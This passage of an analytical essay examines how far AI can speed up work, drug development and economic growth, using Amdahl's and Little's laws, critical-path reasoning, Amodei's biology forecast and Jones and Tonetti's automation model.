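AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Gans draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish the expert parts of a job from the less expert parts. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so wages may rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the most difficult part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. Firms can also change which tasks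 belong to a job. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might have its radiologists talk to other doctors and supervise the AI, or it might have a specialist supervise it. Estimates based on a fixed list of tasks don't account for these changes.

Amodei said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under that much strain may behave in unexpected ways, which could undo his argument. Lichtenberg points out that the Jevons effect takes time, because customers have to discover the cheaper service and workers have to retrain. Amodei also said that companies can choose between doing the same work with fewer people and doing more work with the same people, and that the second takes creativity.

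Gans and Lichtenberg use bank tellers to support different sides of this argument. Gans cites the years after cash machines spread as a reminder that reorganised work and growing demand often arrive together. Lichtenberg treats the same history as a warning, because teller employment eventually fell sharply. The two accounts fit different periods. Cash machines made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them, which kept tellers in work for many years. Later, customers began to bank online and needed fewer branches.

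## Finishing sooner and finishing more

A twelve-year-old whisky takes twelve years to make. If a distillery fills ten times as many casks this year, it will have ten times as much to bottle in twelve years, but it can't bottle any of it sooner. Latency is the time one job takes from start to finish, which here is twelve years. Throughput is the number of jobs finished per unit of time, such as casks per year.

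The order of steps has not mattered so far because output per worker is a kind of throughput, but it does matter to someone waiting for one particular result. For example, a patient with five years to live gains nothing from a tenfold increase in new medicines that begins in year eight.

### The longest chain of steps

To calculate how soon a job can finish, computer scientists use its total work W, the number of workers P and the length C of its critical path. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before.

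finishing time ≥ the larger of W/P and C

P workers can't do more than P hours of work in an hour, and extra workers can't speed up a chain of steps that must be done in order. Richard Brent published an upper limit on the job's duration in 1974. If nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start, the job takes at most C + (W − C)/P hours, where W is the total hours of work and C is the hours in the longest chain.

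A job with 1,000 hours of work and a critical path of 100 hours would take ten workers between 100 and 190 hours. A hundred workers would take between 100 and 109 hours, so hiring a thousand more would save at most nine hours. Running more copies of an AI system is like hiring more workers. Making the system faster shortens individual steps, but the job finishes sooner only if some of those steps are on the critical path.

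When steps overlap, a step's share of the total working time may not show how much sooner the work would finish if that step were faster. Suppose a children's book needs 70 hours of translation and 30 hours of drawing, and two people do these at the same time, so the book is ready after 70 hours. If AI makes the drawing 100 times faster, the book still takes 70 hours, but if it makes the translation 100 times faster instead, the book is ready after 30 hours, a speedup of 2.33. Drawing is then the critical path, so translating even faster wouldn't finish the book any sooner.

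Amdahl's formula, using each step's share of the work, gives speedups of 1.42 for faster drawing and 3.26 for faster translation. These figures are wrong for the latency of this book because the formula adds up the times of steps as if they ran one after another. If both people can translate and draw, the figures are correct for throughput, so faster translation could let the pair finish 3.26 times as many books a year.

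### A drug that takes twelve years

The main stages of drug development can't overlap much, because nobody can test a molecule in patients before chemists have made it. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery takes four years and that trials and regulatory review take eight. Making discovery 100 times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.04, a speedup of 1.49, and instant discovery would raise that only to 1.5.

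A company can respond as Gustafson's engineers did, by taking on more work. If it starts ten times as many programmes a year and the same fraction succeeds, then about eight years later it will begin to get ten times as many approvals a year. But every drug needs its own trials. If each year of a programme costs the same, ten times as many programmes cost 6.7 times the old budget. The old budget pays for only 1.49 times as many programmes, so with fixed spending Amdahl's figure applies to throughput as well.

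Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, shows how many trials would be running at once:

jobs in progress = throughput × latency

All three are long-run averages. A distillery that fills 1,000 casks a year and keeps each for twelve years has 12,000 in its warehouse. If 100 drugs enter trials each year and each stays for eight years, 800 are in trials at any time. If 1,000 enter each year, the number in trials rises to 8,000. Most drugs fail and leave trials early, so the average stay is shorter, but the number in trials still rises tenfold.

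If trials have room for only 800 drugs at once, at most 100 a year can get through. The other 900 each year join a queue, and after five years 4,500 are waiting, enough to fill the trials for 45 years. Faster discovery would then have increased latency. Companies would instead drop most of these candidates, and their gain would depend on how well they chose.

The number of available patients can seriously limit how many trials run at once. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Phase III osteoporosis trials, the last before approval, typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. By Little's law, starting one such trial every year keeps 30,000 to 80,000 people enrolled at any time. Starting ten a year would require 300,000 to 800,000 for osteoporosis alone.

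Competition for patients is worse when companies all pursue the same ideas. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) cites a count by the biotech investor Bruce Booth of more than 100 programmes for each of the eight most popular drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. Booth expects companies to compete for trial patients and scarce capacity for toxicology tests and manufacturing. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), staff at the hospitals and clinics that run trials often face more complicated trials and more paperwork without any increase in capacity.

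Regulators would also need to grow. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, according to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*. If a review takes about a year, ten times as many approvals would mean at least 500 applications under review at once. The essay also says that the industry's pipeline has doubled while yearly approvals have not. By Little's law, drugs must be spending longer in the pipeline, or more must be leaving it as failures.

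### What AI has changed so far

Drug companies report large gains in discovery. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story from November, Novartis's head of biomedical research says the average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, at eight weeks each. It now needs three rounds of four weeks, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12.

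The trials that follow take much longer. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and has a research institute that tracks the industry. Its *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) reports a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. Adding the three years Novartis used to spend on discovery gives 13 years, not counting the safety tests between choosing a candidate and first giving it to people. Novartis's improvement cuts the total to between 11.5 and 12 years, a speedup of 1.08 to 1.13. Instant discovery would give a speedup of 1.3, less than in the illustrative example.

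| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Project start to drug candidate (Novartis) | 3 years | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Rounds of design and testing (Novo Nordisk) | 64 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Enrolling patients in a trial (industry median) | 14.9 months in 2024 | 16.3 months in 2025 |
| First human trial to approval (industry median) | 8.9 years in 2024 | 10 years in 2025 |

So in a single year, clinical development lengthened by about as much time as AI has saved Novartis in discovery. The usual gap between trials also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). These gaps are on the critical path, although no patients are treated during them. Companies use this time to make decisions and prepare the next trial, which AI could plausibly help with.

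None of this proves that AI fails to speed up trials. A drug approved in 2025 after ten years of development entered its first trial around 2015, so the 10-year median mostly reflects how companies worked before they had useful AI. Enrolment times are more recent, but they depend on the mix of diseases. The institute found that cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before but made up a larger share of all trials, which raised the overall enrolment time.

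AI has shortened the trial stage in individual cases. Sanofi told Reuters that an AI-based method let it skip a whole study for choosing the dose of an asthma drug, saving at least a year. But Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), expects AI in trials to be used mostly for statistics and regulatory paperwork. The slow part is setting up hundreds or thousands of sites and finding patients for them.

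The number of AI-enabled drugs in human trials has grown only a little. Researchers counted 129 in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, a growth rate of about 16% a year and far from a tenfold increase. Waqas Haque, a doctor who worked on the count, expects the number to rise sharply over the next one to three years but does not expect faster approvals. As of October 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Zasocitinib, the closest to approval, is due for a decision in early 2027, though people disagree about how much AI contributed to its discovery.

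Success rates could matter more than speed. Nearly nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double approvals without any more drugs entering trials. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes a review Shaywitz wrote with Andreas Bender and others, which compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development. Better clinical success helped most, especially around Phase II, where a drug first has to show that it works in patients.

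AI seems to have raised success rates in Phase I but not clearly in Phase II. In a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, summarised by ProMarket, 80 to 90% succeeded in Phase I, compared with a historical norm of about half. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, which BCG considers normal. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports the same pattern for small companies, whose AI-enabled drugs had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above the rate for similar drugs developed without AI, and an ordinary rate in Phase II.

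Whether the 40% success rate in Phase II is an improvement depends on the comparison. The data firm PitchBook compares it with an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But PitchBook had data on only ten completed trials. Even if all ten were in Phase II and the true success rate was 29%, the chance of four or more successes would be about one in three.

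Pearlman reads the Phase II results as a sign that the bottleneck hasn't moved. Roland is more hopeful because drugs developed with AI don't fail more often in Phase II, as they would if AI were only getting bad drugs through Phase I. If Phase I success rises from 50% to 85% and later success rates stay the same, 1.7 times as many drugs get approved for every hundred that enter trials, but Phase II and Phase III also have to test 1.7 times as many. The success rates support Roland's reading better, but Pearlman's worry applies if the later trials have no room to expand.

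### Experiments that must wait for one another

Running more projects at once can shorten the wait for a cure, even if each project takes as long as before. Suppose each attempt at a cure takes eight years and has a 10% chance of success. Trying one drug at a time takes 80 years on average to produce a success. Trying ten at once gives a 65% chance of at least one success after eight years, provided they succeed or fail independently. If all ten act on the same target and that target does not cause the disease, all ten fail.

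More projects don't help in this way if each one depends on the results of the last. Suppose a disease needs three generations of drugs, each designed from the trial results of the one before. At twelve years each, the third arrives after 36 years. With discovery 100 times faster, it arrives after 24. Running ten programmes in each generation still takes 24 years, unless researchers learn enough from the extra results to skip a generation.

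Sometimes one large first round of experiments can replace several small ones, though it takes more experiments in total. Suppose a chemist wants to find which of 1,024 salt concentrations is the highest that an enzyme tolerates. Each experiment tests one concentration and takes a month. If the chemist runs one experiment at a time, testing the middle of the range and discarding half of it each time, the search takes ten experiments. If the chemist runs m experiments in each round, each round can cut the range into m + 1 parts and keep one of them.

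| Rounds | Experiments in each round | Total experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 month |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 months |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 months |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 months |

Getting the answer ten times sooner takes about a hundred times as many experiments, but two rounds give most of the benefit with only 62. This trade is possible only because the chemist can list every useful experiment in advance. In other research, the next experiment often needs something that the last one produced. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. A thousand copies of AlphaFold's designers in 1975 would still have had to wait for those structures or find a faster way to produce them.

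AI can shorten such a chain by making each round quicker, or by learning more from each round so that fewer are needed. Novo Nordisk reports that halving the length of a round made its work twice as fast, and that needing three rounds instead of eight made it a further 2.7 times faster.

Growth economists account for another cost of parallel research, which is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Charles Jones included it in a 1995 model in which new knowledge in a given year is proportional to

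R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the amount of research, A is existing knowledge and φ shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, as in Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research. The exponent λ measures duplication. Ten times as much research gives ten times as much new knowledge at λ = 1, but only 3.2 times as much at λ = 0.5, because people "step on each other's toes". λ is hard to measure because we can estimate only the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from long-run growth.

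A hundred programmes for one drug target suggest that λ is below 1 in drug development, although rival drugs sometimes turn out better than the first. But λ doesn't account for waiting. In the formula, as long as λ is above zero, enough research can produce any amount of knowledge within a year, whereas a critical path of ten one-year experiments takes ten years whatever λ is. AI might therefore do enough research to make up for duplication and still have to wait for experiments.

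### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known forecast of how far AI could speed up science is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In 2024 he predicted that powerful AI would give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, counted from when there is AI equivalent to his "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He envisions a virtual biologist that plans experiments, directs laboratory robots or people, and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data.

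Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He also rejects the idea that data and social constraints would leave it with little to add. Instead, he asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things, such as the speed of cell growth, stay the same. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, and compares it to an air force with too few planes, which gains little from more pilots.

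His case for a tenfold speedup rests on a small number of discoveries, about one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that more talented researchers could make them ten times as often, for these reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck or long experiments.
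- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
- Many came from small, poorly funded projects.
- Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

The last of these matters most for the critical path. Suppose each discovery takes a year. If the longest chain of discoveries that build on each other in the next hundred has ten links, ten years is just enough for all hundred. If it has thirty, they take thirty years, however many AIs are working. The CRISPR example supports Amodei to some extent, because the 25-year delay came largely from nobody having the idea. But it is easier to see in hindsight that a discovery was overdue than to know which future ones are ready to be made.

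Duplication is a weaker objection to his forecast. At λ = 0.5, making discoveries ten times as often takes a hundred times as much research, which would be a large increase for human researchers but not necessarily for AI.

Amodei expects the speedup to have limits. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both mean progress at least 100 times as fast as now, so they differ only in latency. He argues that experiments and equipment design take a minimum time, and that scientists have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. "Massive parallelism" may be possible on top of that, and AI could reduce the number of repetitions by designing the first round better.

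For medicines, the forecast also depends on trials. Amodei thinks much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from chance. Drugs that work very well move faster, and he cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which were approved in nine months. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish and many are developed in parallel, he thinks "a few tries" would be enough to meet the forecast.

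Trial length therefore determines how many rounds of drug development fit into his decade. If trials took one year, researchers could complete ten rounds of learning from approved drugs. At the current median of ten years, the first drug would be approved as the decade ended, too late for researchers to use its full results in designing a second. Researchers can also learn from earlier-phase trials. If getting through Phase II takes two or three years, three to five rounds fit into a decade.

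Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She was responding to a later interview in which he again guessed that trials would take one year. Even a drug that is almost certain to work needs patients, sites and time for its effects to appear. Her example is osteoporosis, where tests in rats predict so well which drugs will work that 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. The trials still take three to five years, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development, mainly because proving that a drug prevents fractures costs so much.

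This is strong evidence that better predictions alone don't shorten trials. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's original argument, which was about how well drugs work rather than how confidently people can predict that they will. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller or shorter trial than today's drugs do.

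But a large effect helps only once it has had time to appear. The COVID-19 trials could finish quickly because the virus was spreading fast and many people in the comparison groups caught it within months. Manufacturers also began producing vaccine before the results were in, overlapping two stages that normally happen one after the other. Shaywitz gives the contrasting example of diseases that slowly destroy the brain. More computing can't make them progress faster, so researchers can't find out any sooner whether a drug has slowed them. Amodei himself says drugs against ageing will need quicker ways to measure success.

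Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws are bigger obstacles than Amodei believes. Some of these limits could change without AI. Teslo points to Australia, where most early clinical trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told her that these trials start about twice as fast as American ones.

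Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring something that changes early, such as bone density, to predict a later outcome, such as fractures. The early measure is called a surrogate endpoint. Using one can increase throughput as well as reduce latency, because investors prefer drugs that reach the market sooner. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that estimated that getting a treatment to market one year earlier raises investment by 7 to 23%.

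AI may help find such measures, but someone still has to show that they predict patients' outcomes. That usually requires data on both the early measurement and the eventual outcome from many trials, so the first drugs for a disease can't use the shortcut. For bone density, assembling the data and completing the regulator's review took twelve years, even though companies had already run the trials.

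## Whether the unaccelerated share stays fixed

Regulators can shorten drug trials, and AI may take over steps that only people can do today. Both formulas treat the unaccelerated share s as a constant, but over years or decades it can fall. Under Amdahl's law, halving s doubles the ceiling, since the ceiling is 1/s. The running example changes like this as AI makes more and more of the steps 100 times faster:

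| Unaccelerated share (s) | Speedup | Ceiling | Slow steps' share of the new time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.26 | 3.33 | 97.7% |
| 15% | 6.31 | 6.67 | 94.6% |
| 7.5% | 11.9 | 13.3 | 89.0% |
| 3.75% | 21.2 | 26.7 | 79.6% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 100 | 50.3% |
| 0% | 100 | none | 0% |

While slow steps take up most of the time, speeding up another slow step helps much more than making the fast steps even faster. At s = 1%, slow and fast steps take about the same total time, so increasing N helps about as much as reducing s.

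A fall in the unaccelerated share (s) raises the ceiling on speedup more if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is between 0 and 1 than if it is 0, because the ceiling is s^(−1/(1−σ)). Halving s doubles the ceiling at σ = 0, multiplies it by 2.7 at σ = 0.3, and multiplies it by 4 at σ = 0.5.

### Why the biggest gains come last

The gain from speeding up a step depends on what AI has already sped up. Suppose a step takes 10% of a job. If AI makes that step 100 times faster before changing anything else, the whole job runs 1.11 times as fast. If AI speeds up that step last, when the rest of the job is already 100 times faster, the job runs 10.9 times as fast as it did just before.

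*On the Brutality of Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, describes overall growth as the removal of one bottleneck after another. Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links" and argues that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

The delay could be long if the last steps are also the hardest. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars in his slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026. DARPA, a US defence research agency, held a desert race for driverless cars in 2005, more than twenty years earlier. Cars that could handle most of a journey didn't replace many drivers, because someone still had to sit behind the wheel for the rest.

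### Time spent and time needed

The slow steps make up a much larger share of total time when measured after a speedup than before it. In the running example, putting the later figure, 97.7%, into Amdahl's formula gives a ceiling of 1.02 on any further speedup. That ceiling is correct if only the fast steps get even faster. But if AI does half of the slow work 100 times faster, the job drops from 30.7 hours to 15.9, which almost doubles the speed again.

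The American economy shows the same difference between the original share and the current one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of all tasks in private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, with machines doing the rest. Labour's share of income fell much less, from 65% to 58%, so looking at wages alone gives little indication that machines had taken over most of the tasks.

Even a time study done before AI doesn't measure the least human time a job needs. *AI's most important number has never been measured* discusses a 2016 study in which observers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of their day face to face with patients and 49% on health records and other desk work. If only the time with patients had to stay human, the speedup could be at most 1/0.27, or about 3.7 times.

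If patients needed only half of the time that physicians spent with them, the ceiling on the speedup would be 7.4. If they needed all of it, and desk work that took up 10% of the day also needed a physician's judgement, the ceiling would be 2.7.

The unaccelerated share also depends on how the work is categorized. In a study of surgical wards that the essay cites, nurses spent 40 to 56% of their shift on direct patient care but only 31% at the bedside. The ceiling on speedup ranges from 1.8 to 3.2, depending on which of these has to stay human.

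The unaccelerated share, s, can shrink even where the law requires a person to be involved. A radiologist may have to sign every report, but signing takes seconds. If AI does the reading, s can fall a great deal without any change in the law.

The essay proposes comparing many practices to find the one that uses the least human time per patient for equally good results. Economists have used such comparisons on hospitals and bank branches since the 1970s. This would be better than using an average, but even the best practice today may use more human time than necessary. It would also require agreement on what counts as a good result, because some patients come partly for the ten minutes with a doctor.

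### Partial and full automation

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled growth when machines keep taking over tasks. They assumed that people and machines do not get better at individual tasks, and they took the pace of automation as given. In Jones and Tonetti's summary of the result, bottlenecks may hold growth back while automation is partial, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

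Partial automation can go on for a long time without growth speeding up. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling formula implies that the ceiling rises by about x/(1 − σ) a year. With x = 2%, that is 2% a year at σ = 0 and 4% at σ = 0.5. An economy could therefore automate steadily for a century and grow at a constant rate. Growth speeds up only if machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or automate all of them.

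Full automation changes growth because machines can then make more machines without human labor. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output in machines, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year. For every $100 of machines, the economy then adds $8 and loses $5 each year, so the stock of machines grows by 3% a year. If machines become twice as productive, the stock grows by 11% a year, and if their productivity doubles again, by 27%. Ideas that keep improving the machines therefore keep raising the growth rate.

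If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, but output may rise a long way first. For example, if 5% of today's work by cost could never be automated, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, and people could move freely between tasks, output per worker could still rise 72-fold. At 2% growth a year, that would take more than two centuries.

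### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from machines taking over more tasks. In the March 2026 version of their paper, the model divides production into a fixed set of essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them of σ = 0.3. Either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, defined broadly enough to include work that didn't exist a century ago, such as repairing computers. Tilling the soil, for example, is the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and a plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. Inventions in the model are better ways to do old tasks, so new kinds of human work can't raise s.

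When automation is gradual, a firm switches from a person to a machine at the moment when both cost the same. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. In Amdahl's terms, N is 1 on the day a machine takes over the task. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people:

productivity growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

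Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti attribute at most −0.1 percentage points of that to people and other sources. The rest is capital's share of income, which averaged 35%, multiplied by the gap between machInes' and people's productivity growth, which was at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

These numbers depend on how fast machines took over tasks, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, at least 100 tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do. A language model then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business as a whole, and about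 4% in computers and electronics.

At σ = 0.3, a fall of 1.7% a year in the human share accounts for labour productivity growth of 1.7/0.7, or 2.4%, a year. Measured growth is 2.3%, so little is left to attribute to people getting better at their tasks. This calculation also assumes that machines tend to take over tasks where labour costs are above average. Jones and Tonetti justify the assumption with Moravec's paradox, an observation by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking.

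They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, compared with its actual share of 42% in 2023. Further improvements to those machines would then have done little to raise productivity.

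A rough check with Amdahl's law supports this. Labour was 65% of costs in 1950, so even infinitely good machines could have raised productivity at most 1.54-fold if they did only the tasks machines did in 1950 (1.85-fold at σ = 0.3, with free movement). Productivity rose about 2.4-fold. The rest must have come from machines taking over more tasks, people getting better at theirs, or some other source.

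The 87% figure is much less certain. The loss would be 57% of growth if σ were 0.1 and 134% if σ were 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The measure of automation matters even more. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lower limit on machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all growth since 1950 could have come from people and other sources.

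The measure may be unreliable. The paper's instructions to the model for car manufacturing still refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results and warn that the numbers will probably change. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

### Two forecasts from one model

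When modeling the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output, and the higher output funds more research.

The model is run at two speeds. In the slower run, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches 2.5% by 2075, according to the paper's introduction. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. A gain that large suggests growth reaches 2.5% closer to 2060 than to 2075.

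In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out some physical limit.

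Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about how far automation eventually goes: machines take over every task, 3% of tasks stay human forever, or the human share approaches zero without reaching it. At the slower speed of automation, the three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years. Whether automation is ever complete therefore makes little difference to that forecast for 2075, though it determines whether growth eventually explodes.

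The strength of the feedback is a single number, Φ, which they approximate from data as

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / initial growth of output

If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year and output initially grows by 3% a year, an automation rate of 1.7% puts Φ close to 1, and the full model gives 0.95. With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but the economy would take more than a century to get near that rate. An automation rate of 4% gives a Φ of about 2.

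In this formula, σ matters at the slower automation rate, where Φ passes 1 when σ is about 0.32, barely above the assumed 0.3. At the computer industry's rate, Φ is 1.5 even if σ is 0, so the rigid proportions of Amdahl's law don't prevent an explosion if s falls quickly enough.

The forecasts have changed between versions. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti forecast an income gain of 19% over forty years at historical speed, which they lowered to 13% in the March version. The fast scenario in Jones's May slides, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches growth of 13% a year. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a critical post from July, says the scenario reaches that rate in 2040 and that the model's σ is now 0.2.

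### The case for a faster fall

Many AI researchers and company heads expect AI to have large effects on growth within years. Coey attributes most of their disagreement with economists to the economists' belief in weak links. But people who agree about weak links can still disagree about how quickly AI will remove them.

Boaz Barak considers a scenario in which the unautomated share shrinks several-fold every year. If it starts at 30% and shrinks threefold a year, it falls to 10% after one year, 3.3% after two and 1.1% after three. With N = 100, the speedup rises from 3.26 to 9.2, then to 23 and 48. If the share instead shrinks by 1.7% a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti measured, a single threefold fall takes about 65 years.

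One can derive such a pace from the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For software and research tasks, this length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts this trend into a share of tasks by assuming that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks longer than a given length falls as a fixed power of that length. If that power were 1, each doubling would halve the share of tasks out of AI's reach, so that share would shrink by a factor of 3.3 to 8 each year.

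This is a reasonable extrapolation for software but a poor guide to s for the whole economy. A model that succeeds half the time may still need a person to check every result. METR's tasks also don't include work such as bathing care home residents or running drug trials. And when AI takes over one step, it can slow down another, as AI agents slowed code review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

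*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* extends the fast view to physical work. It predicts that robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, because their software can now learn new tasks and mainly needs more computing power and data. It describes most of the remaining problems as ordinary hardware engineering. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will exceed human productivity at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

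The post also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. This is a fair objection to using the historical rate as a forecast, but it doesn't show that robots will arrive by 2030. The post's case for robots rests mostly on laboratory demonstrations of dexterity and an analogy with progress in cognitive tasks.

Jones and Tonetti cite a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Erdil and Besiroglu gave three reasons why it might. Owners can multiply AI workers as they do machines, so growth can feed on itself. The number of AI workers could increase very quickly. And automating many tasks in a short time would by itself raise output sharply. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and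 thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, makes the pace of automation depend on computing power and better algorithms. Investment in chips increases the share of tasks AI can do, which raises output and pays for more chips. A historical average like Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% need not hold in such a model, because s falls much faster if spending on chips grows much faster than it used to.

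The forecasts therefore start from very different paths for s:

| Forecast | Work left to people | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical speed | Shrinks by 1.7% a year at first | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry's speed | Shrinks by about 4% a year at first | Explodes shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
| *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* | Little that growth depends on after about 2030 | At least 30% a year by 2040 |
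| Barak's fast scenario | Shrinks several-fold a year | Amdahl's ceiling rises several-fold a year |

Jones and Tonetti's accounting assumes that when a machine takes over a task, it starts out only as productive as the person it replaces. If its productivity then grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than a person's, it needs about 128 years to become 100 times as productive. AI often starts far ahead, as in the conversations where Claude made tasks 9 to 12 times faster. Each fall in s then brings an immediate gain, which the assumption of gradual automation rules out.

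Even without human bottlenecks, s may not fall to zero, because other things may stay slow or scarce. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* predicts that limits such as energy will matter after 2030. How fast the economy could then grow depends on how quickly machines can build power stations and mines. The historical automation rate and METR's measurements provide little evidence about that building speed.

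### When AI speeds up AI research

AI research is a special case because progress in it could make the unaccelerated share, s, fall faster everywhere else. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing hardware, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion.

His model separates the two quantities in Amdahl's formula. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, so raising it lowers s. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power, and it corresponds roughly to N. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. The tasks people still have to do hold back the rest if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power has to cover more tasks if only capability does.

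Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of another 900. If AI can do half of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula, with his value of σ = 0.61, gives as much research as about 420 people could do without AI. Unlimited computing power would raise this only to about 590. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the laboratory does the work of 1,000 people. The ability to do more than 90% adds nothing, because the laboratory doesn't have enough computing power to use it, and researchers still do some of the tasks that AI could do.

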